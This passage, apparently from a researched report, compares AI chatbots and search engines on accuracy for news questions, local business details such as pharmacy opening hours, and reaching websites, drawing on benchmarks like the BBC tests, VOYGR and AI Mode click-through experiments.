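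The mariner question also raises doubt about what the test counts as wrong, because the industry's figure may be as defensible as the BBC's. Some of the answers counted as errors reflect disagreements between sources, and in those cases a user would need to be told that the figures differ.

### Questions that contain a mistake

People often half remember the news, so their questions take something untrue for granted (a false premise). To test the effect of false premises, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of 100 US & Canada questions and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

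For example, the BBC reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the figure "according to the Heritage Foundation" and offered 53% as an option. Another question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, although the article had described the nine people who died. The tempting option was "six friends and three guides", which adds up to nine.

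| Model | Noticed the false premise | Gave the correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The same four models scored 88–96% on ordinary questions from the service. Random guessing among six options would score about 17%, so GPT-5 was barely better than chance.

One column measures how often each chatbot noticed the false detail, and the other measures how often it answered correctly. In its reasoning, Claude often pointed out the false detail but then chose a wrong option. The test counts that as a failure, though a person reading the full reply would have seen the warning. Grok noticed fewer false details but got more final answers right, which the researchers attribute to its search often finding the correct facts. GPT-5 did badly on both measures and accepted the false detail in 64%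 of cases.

How much this matters depends on how often people's questions contain a misremembered detail. Suppose a user asks 100 questions and 10 of them do. Grok 4, the strong system in this example, answers 96% of sound questions and 70% of flawed ones correctly. GPT-5, the weak one, answers 88% and 19% correctly.

| | Strong system | Weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the 90 sound questions | 86.4 | 79.2 |
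| Right answers to the 10 flawed questions | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Right answers out of 100 | 93.4 | 81.1 |
| Wrong answers out of 100 | 6.6 | 18.9 |

The flawed questions lower the strong system's accuracy by 2.6 points and the weak system's by 6.9. They make up a tenth of the questions but account for more than two-fifths of each system's wrong answers. Real users also don't get a list of options to choose from. If removing the options lowers accuracy on the sound questions by the 13 and 15 points measured in April, the strong system would answer about 82 of 100 questions correctly and the weak system about 68.

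The 10% figure is an assumption, and the test used altered details designed to mislead. A misspelled name would probably cause fewer errors. The researchers say this part of the study, based on four days of questions in one language, tests the models' limits and does not measure routine use.

Making chatbots more suspicious of questions would have a drawback, because they sometimes reject true premises. They did this in the replies about Maduro, and Gemini did it when two broadcasters in the BBC and EBU audit asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction. But two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station, instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

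### The same model with a different search tool

If retrieval causes most of the errors, changing a model's search tool should change its score. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested this with 200 questions about events in November and December 2025. GPT-5.1 wrote each question from several articles about the same event, so a model usually had to combine sources to answer it. One of the researchers checked every question. The models wrote short answers instead of choosing from a list.

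Most models used a search tool that the researchers built, which allowed up to five searches and five page visits. The researchers also tested two models with the search tools that those models' developers sell.

| Model | No internet | Researchers' search tool | Developer's search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 40.0% |
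| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% | not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 49.5% | not tested |

GPT-5.2 gained 16 points with OpenAI's search tool, while Claude lost 42 with Anthropic's. Zhang and colleagues could only guess why, because the companies disclose little about how the tools work.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 90% of the BBC questions correctly with Anthropic's search, but only 40% of these. The lack of answer options explains some of the gap, but removing the options in the BBC test lowered the models' scores by only 11–22 points. Questions that draw on several articles are also harder. The full explanation is unclear, but a model's name is a poor guide to how well it will answer questions about the news.

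The scores without internet access are much lower than the 51–61% in the BBC test, which again shows how much a list of options helps when a model lacks the information. Some of the few correct answers were good guesses. For instance, several models inferred from the CIA's long history of covert operations abroad that it was the US agency behind a strike on a Venezuelan dock.

Being able to search again usually helped. GPT-5.2 rose from 62.5% with one search to 74% with five, but Claude fell from 82% to 67% when the limit went from five searches to seven. The models also searched more often than they opened pages. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches and 0.6 page visits per question, so it must often have answered from the short excerpts in the search results. These excerpts can easily leave out that a figure is provisional.

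### Why some audits report far more failures

The BBC scores may be hard to believe for anyone who has read that chatbots get the news wrong half the time, or even 90% of the time. The results differ mostly because the tests define failure differently.

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a shared set of 30 questions for the BBC and EBU audit. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added its own opinions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, while 20% had a significant problem with accuracy.

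The start-up Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the months before May 2026. The test covered 3,136 prompts and 12,542 answers, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. An answer failed if it contained a factual error, leaned towards one party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. On elections, 90% of answers failed. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

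| Test | What was judged | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, with options | One detail | Wrong option | 12% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, without options | One detail | Wrong detail | 29–30% |
| BBC and EBU | Whole answer | Significant problem with accuracy | 20% |
| BBC and EBU | Whole answer | Significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Forum AI, all topics | Whole answer | At least one factual error | 30% |
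| Forum AI, elections | Whole answer | Error, slant or poor source | 90% |

If only factual mistakes count, the range shrinks from 12–90% to 12–36%. Answer length could explain much of the remaining variation. Suppose a chatbot gives an answer with ten facts, each with a 96% chance of being right. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.96^10, or about 66%, so about 34% of such answers would contain at least one error.

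The kind of question matters too. In the broadcasters' audit, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. That toll had kept rising as rescuers worked, and reports with different totals stayed online.

Both audits have weaknesses. The broadcasters judged how chatbots treated their own industry's work, and they asked the chatbots to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. That request probably raised the number of sourcing problems, since some broadcasters restrict AI companies' access to their content. The models tested are also old. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% to 37% in the six months between the two rounds. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to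 continue the research on a rolling basis, but it was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Forum AI used AI judges that agreed with its human experts 86% of the time, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about a low error rate such as ChatGPT's 9%. Gemini's error rate was 25%, Claude's 41% and Grok's 43%. This order nearly reverses that of the BBC test, where Grok came second and GPT-5 fifth. Forum AI tested newer models, and the chatbots may differ in how many claims they make per answer, so neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing a chatbot. When the results came out, Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data.

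None of these tests scores a page of search results the way it scores a chatbot's answers. Suzgun and colleagues wanted to give their questions to human readers but couldn't arrange it quickly enough each day, so nobody knows how someone with a search engine and a few minutes would have done. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test that did score both tools, but only on false stories spread by foreign governments.

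### Getting a better answer about the news

A chatbot that searches the web will usually be right about a settled event that many outlets have covered, such as a match result or the winner of an election. Asking it to search and telling it today's date helps. If it says an event never happened, the user should check a results page or a news site before believing it, particularly if the reply cites nothing recent.

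Users should leave out any detail they aren't sure of. For example, asking "Who has estimated how much of Project 2025 the White House has carried out?" is safer than asking a question that names the wrong organisation. If the detail matters, they can ask about it separately.

A search results page is better than a chatbot for a number that is still changing, such as a death toll, because the reader can compare the dates of several reports. It is also better for exact quotations. In the BBC and EBU audit, 12% of the chatbot answers that quoted someone had a significant problem with the quotation. In one answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity made up two quotations and altered a third.

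For local news, especially in Hindi, the user can go straight to a local outlet or search in the local language. A chatbot that answers a question about an Indian village from an English encyclopedia has probably missed the local report.

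## Finding a place and checking that it is open

News outlets rarely report a change in a shop's hours. A pharmacy that stops opening on Sundays may only edit a line on its website and tape a notice to the door. Search engines deal with this by keeping a business listing for each place, which records its name, address, phone number, hours and status.

ChatGPT and Gemini can now read such records too. Chatbots that use them invent far fewer businesses but still give wrong addresses and phone numbers fairly often. Both tools give wrong answers when the record itself is wrong.

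### How Google keeps a listing current

Google's business listings, called Business Profiles, appear in its search results, in Google Maps and in other companies' apps. Google compiles each one from web pages it has crawled (including the business's own site), data it licenses from other companies, contributions from users and owners, and its own dealings with the business.

The owner usually knows a business's hours best. Once Google has verified that someone represents a business, that person can set opening and closing times for each day of the week. Google's *Edit your business hours* explains that a shop that closes for lunch needs two entries for the same day, and that a service with its own timetable, such as delivery, can have separate hours. A pharmacy counter inside a supermarket may need separate hours because it can close long before the shop does.

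Owners also need to enter public holiday hours separately, as "special hours" that override the normal week for up to six days in a row. Google's *How to set Special hours* recommends confirming the hours for official holidays even when they are the same as usual, so that customers can rely on them. If the owner enters nothing, Google shows the ordinary hours with a warning that they may differ that day.

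Google's *Mark your business as closed* describes two flags for longer closures. "Temporarily closed" is for a business that shuts for more than seven days, for the off-season or indefinitely. A business with this flag can rank below open ones in a broad search such as "pharmacy". A "permanently closed" business may still appear in searches for its name, but with a clear label.

Customers and others who know a place can also mark it on Google Maps as closed, moved, reopened or not at that address. Google reviews these reports before it changes the map, which can take some time.

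Google also phones or texts businesses automatically to confirm details such as opening hours. It marks any resulting change as "Pending" during its review, which can take up to five business days. Google may also change a listing when other sources suggest that it is out of date, and owners can't manage all of these changes through their profile. According to Search Engine Roundtable, a news site about search engines, owners in some regions can now see when Google collected a detail and which call or message it came from, and can reject the detail.

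Any of these routes can introduce mistakes. Anyone can suggest an edit to a listing (Search Engine Land, *6 Google Business Profile questions asked and answered*), so a mistaken or malicious report may be published. The marketing agency DAC points out in *Google Texting Businesses to Validate Google Business Profile Information* that the employee who answers the phone may not know the holiday hours and may mistake a text from Google for spam. Permanent closures are probably the hardest to keep up with, because an owner who has gone out of business has little reason to report it. The listing may stay "open" until a customer or Google notices.

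### How the user's position affects the results

Google orders local results mainly by relevance, distance and prominence. Relevance is how well a listing matches the search, which is one reason Google urges owners to fill in every field. Distance is how far the business is from the searcher. If the searcher hasn't shared a location, Google uses whatever it knows about where they are. Prominence is how well known the business is, which Google judges partly by how many websites link to it and how many reviews it has.

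Google keeps the details of its ranking confidential, but the first pharmacy on the list isn't necessarily the nearest. One with hundreds of reviews could appear above a closer, little-known one. Users can easily spot this on the map beside the list.

Google mostly answers local queries with these stored records, although it now writes answers to many other queries. Search Engine Journal's *AI Answers About Your Locations Are Often Wrong* reports an analysis by Whitespark, a local-search company, of direct local searches such as "personal injury lawyers in Phoenix". A panel of local listings appeared for 93% of these searches and an AI Overview for 15%, whereas AI Overviews appeared for 92% of informational questions.

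### Where chatbots get the same facts

The worst source for opening hours is model memory, which holds little about small shops and may be years out of date.

Web retrieval is better, but the pages it finds vary in how current they are. When a writer for Search Engine Land asked ChatGPT for dry cleaners in Red Hook, Brooklyn, that opened on Sundays, it returned a map and three listings. Its sources included a city guide, the businesses' own websites, Reddit and Yelp. A dry cleaner's own website may well have the right hours, but a city guide may never have been updated.

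Chatbot companies can also license place data. In July 2026 Yelp agreed to supply OpenAI with reviews, ratings, photos and other business details, according to Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (2026). Foursquare, which maintains a database of more than 100 million places, says its data powers ChatGPT search.

The most direct way for a chatbot to check a place is to look up its current record in a map database, as a search results page does. Gemini can do this through Google Maps.

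### ChatGPT's local results

A ChatGPT user who asks for somewhere nearby may now get a map, a list of businesses and a panel for each one. The panels arrived in December 2025 and open when the user clicks a business's name, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Gains Local Knowledge Panels* (2025). They resemble the panels on Google's results pages. They were not always up to date. When the site's writer looked up their own company, the panel showed a photo of the building the company had occupied about 20 years earlier, at a different address.

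OpenAI discloses some of its data partners but not which one supplied a given set of hours, so outsiders have had to work it out. The clearest evidence comes from a ChatGPT user in Dubai, who inspected the data behind one answer on 4 July 2026 and described it in *Yelp is licensing its reviews to ChatGPT*. The user had asked which nearby pharmacies were open, and ChatGPT received records for 28 businesses. Each record had an address, coordinates, a distance in metres, a rating, a review count, a field for whether the business was open at that moment, and an identification number from Google Maps. Brad Brewer, whom Search Engine Roundtable quotes, had found a similar connection to Google in December, when a web address that Brewer changed in a Google listing changed at once in ChatGPT.

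Yelp did not appear in the Dubai data, but that test ran nearly three weeks before the Yelp deal became public, and few people in Dubai use Yelp. In August, Steady Demand (2026) ran 2,880 prompts covering 12 metropolitan areas and 12 types of business. ChatGPT credited Yelp on its business cards in about 96% of runs and almost never cited Foursquare. The test counted only visible credits, so ChatGPT could still have used Foursquare's data without citing it. ChatGPT probably combines data from several suppliers, and the mix seems to depend on the country and the date.

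The wording of a request may matter too. When one person in Dubai tried two queries, the one with "near me" triggered the separate system for business records, while a request for coffee "in Dubai" led to an ordinary web search with a map on top. OpenAI may have changed the system since.

A "near me" search is only useful if ChatGPT knows where the user is. By default, it estimates the location from the user's internet address, which is accurate enough for a weather forecast but not for choosing between two pharmacies in the same city. A VPN, which routes traffic through another location, can make the estimate wrong, and so can an old address in ChatGPT's saved memories. Since late March 2026, users have been able to share their device's location instead (Search Engine Roundtable, *ChatGPT Enables Location Sharing For More Localized Near Me Results*, 2026). The setting is off by default.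 OpenAI may pass the location on to the companies that supply its business listings.

The newest change is a beta version of business profiles in ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 10 November 2026 and announced in *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*. Owners can use the profiles to correct their hours and contact details, according to Komando (2026) in *How to claim your business in ChatGPT*. The analyst Greg Sterling tried claiming a profile and found it fairly simple, with one check that he controlled the business's website and another of his identity. Sterling (2026), in *ChatGBP, AI Sidebar, Google Says 99% Use It, Yahoo AI, the Broligarchs*, adds that both local shops and online businesses can have a profile, but that having one doesn't guarantee a place in ChatGPT's answers. Google has spent years persuading owners to maintain their listings and OpenAI is only starting, so for now most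 of the hours in ChatGPT presumably still come from other companies' records.

### Gemini's use of Google Maps

Google's developer documentation describes how apps built on Gemini can use Google Maps. When a user asks for nearby coffee shops, Gemini recognises that the question is about places and calls the Maps tool, which searches Google Maps by text, much as a person would. The app can also supply the user's latitude and longitude. The tool uses these coordinates for "near me" requests but mostly ignores them when the user names a place. Gemini then writes its answer from the details Maps returns, such as addresses, opening hours and reviews, and links to the listings it used.

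The Maps database covers more than 250 million places, and Google updates it daily, according to Brosman and Bruderer (2025), in *Your AI is now a local expert*. They also explain how Gemini can choose between Maps and web search. It would use web search for a request for the best things to do in Barcelona and Maps for "is the Sagrada Familia open now?"

Since December 2025, Google's Gemini app has started its answers about places with a map, followed by a card for each place with photos, ratings and review highlights, Android Authority reported. Google has also put Gemini inside Google Maps through Ask Maps, a feature that accepts full questions in the app where people already look up directions. *Ask anything about any place on Maps with Gemini* (Ramani, 2026) introduced the feature to users in India in March 2026.

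Developers have to switch on the connection to Google Maps, so an app built on Gemini may not have it. Google warns that the results may differ from actual conditions, and it forbids developers to use the tool for emergency response services.

### A pharmacy that is open now

The answer to "Is there a pharmacy near me open now?" depends on the same five things whether it comes from a results page or a chatbot.

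| Step | How it can fail | How the user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Right place | The tool misjudges where the user is, or picks a shop that sells only cosmetics | The map or the street name looks wrong |
| Still trading | The pharmacy closed for good last spring | Often not until arrival |
| Right branch | The hours belong to another branch of the same chain | The address differs from the one on the map |
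| Right hours today | The tool misses a public holiday or a lunch break | A holiday warning, or a call to the pharmacy |
| Right local time | The tool compares the hours with a clock in another time zone | The stated closing time has already passed |

Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 97% of the time. The chance that all five succeed is 0.97^5, or about 86%, so roughly one answer in seven involves at least one mistake. The 97% is an illustrative assumption, but the calculation shows how a tool can be good at every step and still send people to places that are closed.

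Multiplying the figures assumes that a failure at one step doesn't make a failure at another any more or less likely. Real failures probably cluster. If nobody maintains a listing, its status and its hours are both likely to be out of date. The share of answers free of mistakes could range from 85%, if no answer contained more than one failure, to 97%, if all the failures fell on the same few answers. So 86% is close to the worst result that five steps of this quality can produce.

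A chatbot can get a step wrong and still give the right answer. If a listing gives a pharmacy's closing time as 6 pm but it really closes at 5 pm, "Yes, it's open" is wrong only between 5 and 6 pm, and someone who asks at 11 am won't find out about the mistake. A chatbot that looks up the wrong branch will also be right if both branches keep the same hours.

The map on a results page shows the user which branch is closest and whether the search engine has put them in the right town. A chatbot that replies with a single sentence leaves this out, though ChatGPT and Gemini can show some of it in maps and cards. How a chatbot checks whether the place is open depends on the type of data. The records in the Dubai test had a field for whether each pharmacy was open, but a chatbot that takes the hours from a web page has to work out the day and local time itself.

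### What the tests found

The most detailed test is VOYGR's *LLM Local Search Benchmark*. In February and March 2026, VOYGR gave 345 requests to models from four companies. The requests included finding restaurants, checking hours, planning routes and booking tables in more than 50 cities, and about 70% concerned places outside the United States and Western Europe. VOYGR tested seven set-ups, some with web search and some without, and collected 2,415 answers. Gemini scored the answers, and VOYGR's system checked each place against Google Search and Google Maps.

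| Model, with search on | Overall score out of 100 | Places real, open and where stated | Matched the request | Answers scoring below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7 | 92% | 85% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4 | 92% | 77% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9 | 89% | 76% | 15% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 80.4 | 86% | 69% | 24% |

VOYGR counted a place as fatally flawed if it was invented, permanently closed or in the wrong area. Without search, about one in five of Claude's recommendations had such a flaw. In one case, Claude ranked five yoga studios in the Hawthorne District of Portland, Oregon, with class prices and instructors' specialities, but four of the five didn't exist. With search on, 12% of Perplexity's recommendations and 1.6% of Gemini's were fatally flawed. VOYGR puts the rate for OpenAI's model at 8%, but it may have got this figure by subtracting the model's 92% accuracy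 score from 100%. Gemini got the same accuracy score with a much lower rate of fatal flaws, so the true figure for OpenAI could be well under 8%.

Search helped most when users wanted suggestions for a place, raising scores by 10 to 21 points. Even with search on, the four models scored 70 to 87 on these 105 requests, compared with 88 to 95 on the 100 requests for details about a place the user already had in mind.

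When VOYGR asked for help booking a table at Proper, a restaurant in Buenos Aires that had closed permanently, all seven set-ups explained how to book. The models also ignored part of a request. When VOYGR asked for affordable rooftop bars in the Gangnam district of Seoul, they named real bars, but half were champagne lounges with $30 cocktails. No model mentioned that affordable rooftop bars may be hard to find in Gangnam. A chatbot that ignores "open now" in the same way could recommend a pharmacy that is closed.

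VOYGR did not test an ordinary results page. Birdeye, which sells software for managing listings, tested one in 2025 with about 2,400 "near me" searches in urban, suburban and rural Illinois for dentists, healthcare, restaurants and self-storage. Google and Bing ranked highest and were practically tied, according to Near Media's *Search Beats AI, Google 'Gaslighting,' Double Pack, GBP Slackers*. Yelp and ChatGPT came next, close together, then Gemini and the other chatbots, with DeepSeek last. ChatGPT returned 40% fewer listings than Google and Bing. It did well in cities but poorly in more remote places.

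The chatbots made several kinds of error that the search engines did not, including inventing businesses and suggesting places too far away to be useful. Birdeye found that many of the platforms listed closed clinics as open and chatbots often confused general dentists with specialists such as orthodontists. Users can't tell from a ranking how often to expect such errors, though, and all of these chatbots have changed a great deal since 2025.

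Searchable, which sells a service that tracks what chatbots write about companies, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity on 165 London businesses. It asked 13,365 questions about the businesses' services, contact details, size and founding dates. Search Engine Journal reports that the chatbots got at least one basic fact wrong or left it out for 93% of the businesses. They gave at least one false fact for half of the smaller businesses and 32% of the larger ones.

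Those percentages look worse than they are because Searchable asked 81 questions about each business. If a chatbot got only 1% of answers wrong and its errors were independent, it would still have about a 56% chance (1 − 0.99^81) of making at least one error in 81 answers. The share of businesses with an error is therefore a poor measure of how reliable a single answer is.

In a second, more useful test, Searchable asked the same three chatbots more than 72,000 questions about British high-street retailers, and one answer in 16 was false, according to the trade site 365 Retail. The error rate was 4% for ChatGPT, 5% for Gemini and 10% for Perplexity. Postcodes were wrong most often, about one time in ten, even though the questions named the town or city. The typical wrong address was just over a kilometre from the right one, but 15% were at least 20 miles away. Two branches of a chain in the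 same town are about a kilometre apart, so some of these errors may have occurred at the "right branch" step.

The highest error rates come from Insites' *Does ChatGPT hallucinate local businesses?*, which covers 10,000 American local businesses. ChatGPT recognised about 94% of them and Perplexity 93%, but only 56% of ChatGPT's results and 48% of Perplexity's fully matched the business's Google listing. The main problem was phone numbers, which didn't match in 30% of ChatGPT's results and 39% of Perplexity's. In under 2% of results, nothing matched, which suggests the chatbot had described another business or made one up.

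Many of the phone mismatches may be harmless. Businesses often use separate numbers to track which advertisement a caller saw, and those numbers reach the same shop. Insites also acknowledges that many small businesses don't keep their Google listings up to date, so the chatbot may sometimes have been right. The Insites breakdown covers names, phone numbers and websites, but not hours.

A much lower number, 1.2%, which people sometimes cite as evidence that ChatGPT is bad at local search, is the share of business locations it recommended in a study by SOCi, a marketing software company. The study looked at more than 350,000 locations, and Google's panel of three local results showed the same brands far more often. Being recommended matters to the businesses, but a user who needs one open pharmacy loses nothing if ChatGPT leaves out 50 others.

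### How far to trust the tests

All five companies sell services that businesses are more likely to buy if they worry about errors or being overlooked. That doesn't make the results false, but it affects which numbers reach the headlines. For example, the same Searchable test can be reported as "64% of retailers had a false fact" or "one answer in 16 was false".

The choice of answer key matters just as much.

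| Test | What counted as correct | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| VOYGR | Google Search and Google Maps, with Gemini as judge | Favours Gemini and hides errors in Google's listings |
| Insites | The business's Google listing | Counts a chatbot as wrong when the listing is out of date |
| Searchable, London | Company register and official profiles | May penalise a correct shop address that differs from the registered office |
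| Searchable, high street | Information verified for each retailer | Depends on how well Searchable checked it |

If a test uses Google's listings as its answer key, a results page that shows those listings automatically gets full marks. A chatbot that correctly reports that a pharmacy shut down in March loses points if Google Maps still lists it as open. A fairer test would involve phoning or visiting a random sample of businesses, including some on public holidays, and asking both tools at the same moment whether each one was open. It would also count both kinds of error, since a user wrongly told that a pharmacy is open wastes a trip, and a user wrongly told that it is closed goes to one further away and may never learn that they didn't need to.

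VOYGR's results may also be out of date, because it tested GPT-5.2 and ChatGPT moved to GPT-6 in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The newer model may choose the right record more often, but it can't correct an error in the record.

### Is the problem the data or the model?

VOYGR argues that chatbots get places wrong because they lack fresh, verified data, and that better prompts won't fix this. Comparing Gemini with its rivals is one way to test this claim, since Google owns both the model and the listings. If access to data is what matters, Gemini should do better.

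Lookup does help chatbots avoid naming places that don't exist. VOYGR used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model from Google's faster, cheaper line, yet with lookup it had the lowest rate of fatal flaws, at 1.6%. The rate was 12–22% among set-ups without any lookup. The answer key certainly helped Gemini, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The 1.6% is mainly evidence that Gemini repeated Google's records faithfully.

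Other results fit the idea less well. In Searchable's high-street test, which did not rely on Google's listings alone, Gemini made slightly more errors than ChatGPT. In Birdeye's test, Google's search engine tied for first place while Gemini finished behind ChatGPT. Google's ownership of the listings was therefore not enough to put Gemini ahead of ChatGPT in either test. Gemini may not have used Maps for every question, or may have picked the wrong record when it did.

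The closed restaurant in Buenos Aires supports the same conclusion. VOYGR checked places against Google's data, so a tool with access to that data could presumably have found that Proper had closed. But when asked for help with a booking, none of the models, including Gemini with search on, first confirmed that the restaurant still existed. Gemini also did worse than GPT-5.2 at matching what the user had asked for (77% versus 85%), and this matching depends more on the model than on the listings.

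So VOYGR's explanation is right about invented businesses but incomplete about the rest. A chatbot needs good records, but it also has to look them up each time and choose the right one. Google Search's advantage in records is shrinking now that ChatGPT has a deal with Yelp and has shown businesses with Google's own identification numbers.

### Before setting out

Either tool will do for a large shop on an ordinary weekday if it shows a map and a current listing. A chatbot's answer should include the full street address, today's hours and a link to the source. If it gives only a name and "open now", the user can ask for the rest or open the listing. A ChatGPT user who gets results for the wrong area can add a postcode or neighbourhood, or turn on location sharing.

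Checking the address is the quickest way to catch a mix-up between branches. The user should also check the listing for a closure flag, a holiday warning, and separate hours for services such as the pharmacy counter. Review dates can help too, since a place that received steady reviews until six months ago may have closed.

Phoning ahead is worthwhile on a public holiday, before a long drive, or when the business is small or rural. The number should come from the business's own website where possible, because many of the phone numbers chatbots gave in the Insites test did not match. Someone who needs medicine urgently should phone before relying on either tool. Checking a chatbot's answer against Google Maps is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both answers may come from the same listing.

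## Reaching a website, a product or a live figure

A chatbot can give someone a pharmacy's phone number in its answer. But someone who wants to log in to a bank account, buy a charger, watch a video or post in a forum has to reach a particular page, and a description of that page isn't enough. A chatbot can also state a live figure, such as a share price, but the figure may be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

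### Getting to a known site

Navigational queries are easy for a search engine. When a user types a bank's name, the bank's own site appears at or near the top of the results. The result shows the site's address, so the user can check it before clicking.

A chatbot that gives a website's address from memory generates it like any other text, so the address may look right but not exist. A chatbot with web retrieval can copy the address from a search result, which is much safer. Either way, the user has to wait for a reply and then find the link in it. AI Mode's new card for navigational queries removes some of this inconvenience.

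Since 31 August 2026, website owners have been able to remove their sites from AI Overviews and AI Mode without losing their place in ordinary results. Sites that do this could become harder to reach through AI Mode, but so far very few seem to have done it. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) examined 14,871 sites that block at least one AI company's crawler and found that more than 99.5% still appeared as sources in AI Overviews a week after the option opened.

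People don't often leave an AI answer for a website. They clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to an AI Overview, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which covers a month of browsing by 900 Americans. Shi and colleagues found a referral to a website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, against 31.1% of Google queries. But people may take different questions to each tool, so it would take an experiment to isolate the tool's effect.

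### When every search went to AI Mode

Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason, Yakov Bart, Christo Wilson and Danaé Metaxa ran one in March 2026 and published it in August as *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*. They recruited 1,100 Chrome users in the United States whose main search engine was Google, according to Search Engine Journal's *People Aren’t Leaving Google For AI. They’re Using Both*. After observing them for three days, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups for a week:

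- ordinary Google, including AI Overviews
- Google with the AI Overviews hidden
- Google with every search sent to AI Mode.

Before the week began, participants used AI Mode for 0.6% of their searches. In the AI Mode group, the share rose to 94.7%.

| Measure | Effect of sending searches to AI Mode |
|---|---|
| Click-through to outside websites | Down 18.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.3 to 22.2) |
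| Search sessions per day | Down 0.92, from an average of 4.0 |
| Average length of a session | Up 0.43 minutes |
| Participants who clicked through to Reddit | Down 21.2 points |
| Participants who clicked through to a news site | Down 12.5 points |
| Participants who clicked through to Wikipedia | Down 9.9 points |
| Participants who used Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo | Up 11.2 points |

Fewer clicks can be harmless, since someone who asked for a date and got it has no reason to open a website. But that doesn't seem to explain the whole fall, because participants were less happy than before. They gave lower ratings for trust, satisfaction and usefulness, and more of them turned to another search engine. The number of search sessions fell by almost a quarter, and the heaviest Google users cut back most.

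Of the 309 people in the AI Mode group who answered an open-ended question, 47 (15%) reported trouble reaching specific websites. One wrote that when they entered a site, "it would tell me about the website instead." Because the question was open-ended, others may have had the same trouble but written about something else. The 15% is a share of respondents, so it doesn't measure how often searches for a particular site failed.

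The experiment's main limitation is that it forced people to use AI Mode. When free to choose, they had used it for about one search in 170, presumably for searches that suited it. In the experiment, they also had to use it for all their searches for login pages and shops. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what happens when people choose AI Mode freely, but a good test of whether AI Mode can replace a results page altogether. Some of the fall in ratings may also come from losing a familiar tool, whatever replaced it.

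A week is too short to show whether people would have adapted. The participants were younger, better educated and more left-wing than Americans in general. AI Mode showed no ads at the time, and the researchers expect clicks and satisfaction to change when ads appear. Google has also changed its models since March and added the navigational card.

Forced use has become a little less artificial, however, because by August 2026 Google was opening some AI Overviews straight into AI Mode, according to Stacked Marketer's *AI is rewriting your search results, your ad copy* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026) covers the same change.

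The group with hidden AI Overviews clicked through more often, by 8.8 points among participants whose browser extension worked. Google changed its page partway through the study, which stopped the extension from hiding about half of the Overviews.

### A similar experiment with more dropouts

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had already tried the same three conditions on 1,065 people for two weeks in January and February. Their AI Mode group of 295 people shrank much faster than the other two. Some participants removed the researchers' browser extension, and others installed one that adds "udm=14" to the address of each Google search, which brings up a plain page of web links.

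The people who most wanted links probably dropped out of Agarwal and Sen's AI Mode group first. If so, those who stayed would have clicked less than average anyway and been easier to please. Agarwal and Sen therefore call their AI Mode results exploratory. Those results also show a large fall in clicks. Wang's team found no evidence of extra dropout in its own AI Mode group, which makes its estimate more trustworthy.

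Agarwal and Sen have firmer results for AI Overviews. On searches that would normally show an Overview, people clicked an average of 0.61 outside links when the extension hid it and 0.38 when it didn't, which is 38% fewer. Clicks on ads hardly changed, and hiding the Overviews made no difference to how people rated their searches.

The Overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page. When they were lower down, people clicked about 0.7 links per search with or without them. Google may put an Overview lower when it expects people to want a website, but the experiment didn't vary the position, so it can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the kind of query.

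### Buying and booking

A chatbot is more useful for choosing a product than for finding a seller or paying. In May 2026, Google's Nick Fox told advertisers that he had been shopping for a white, flat, USB-A charger for his cats' water fountain (Smith reports the talk). A chatbot can take all those requirements in one sentence and explain whether a given charger will suit the fountain. A search engine supplies product listings with photos, prices and sellers, and the buyer does most of the sorting.

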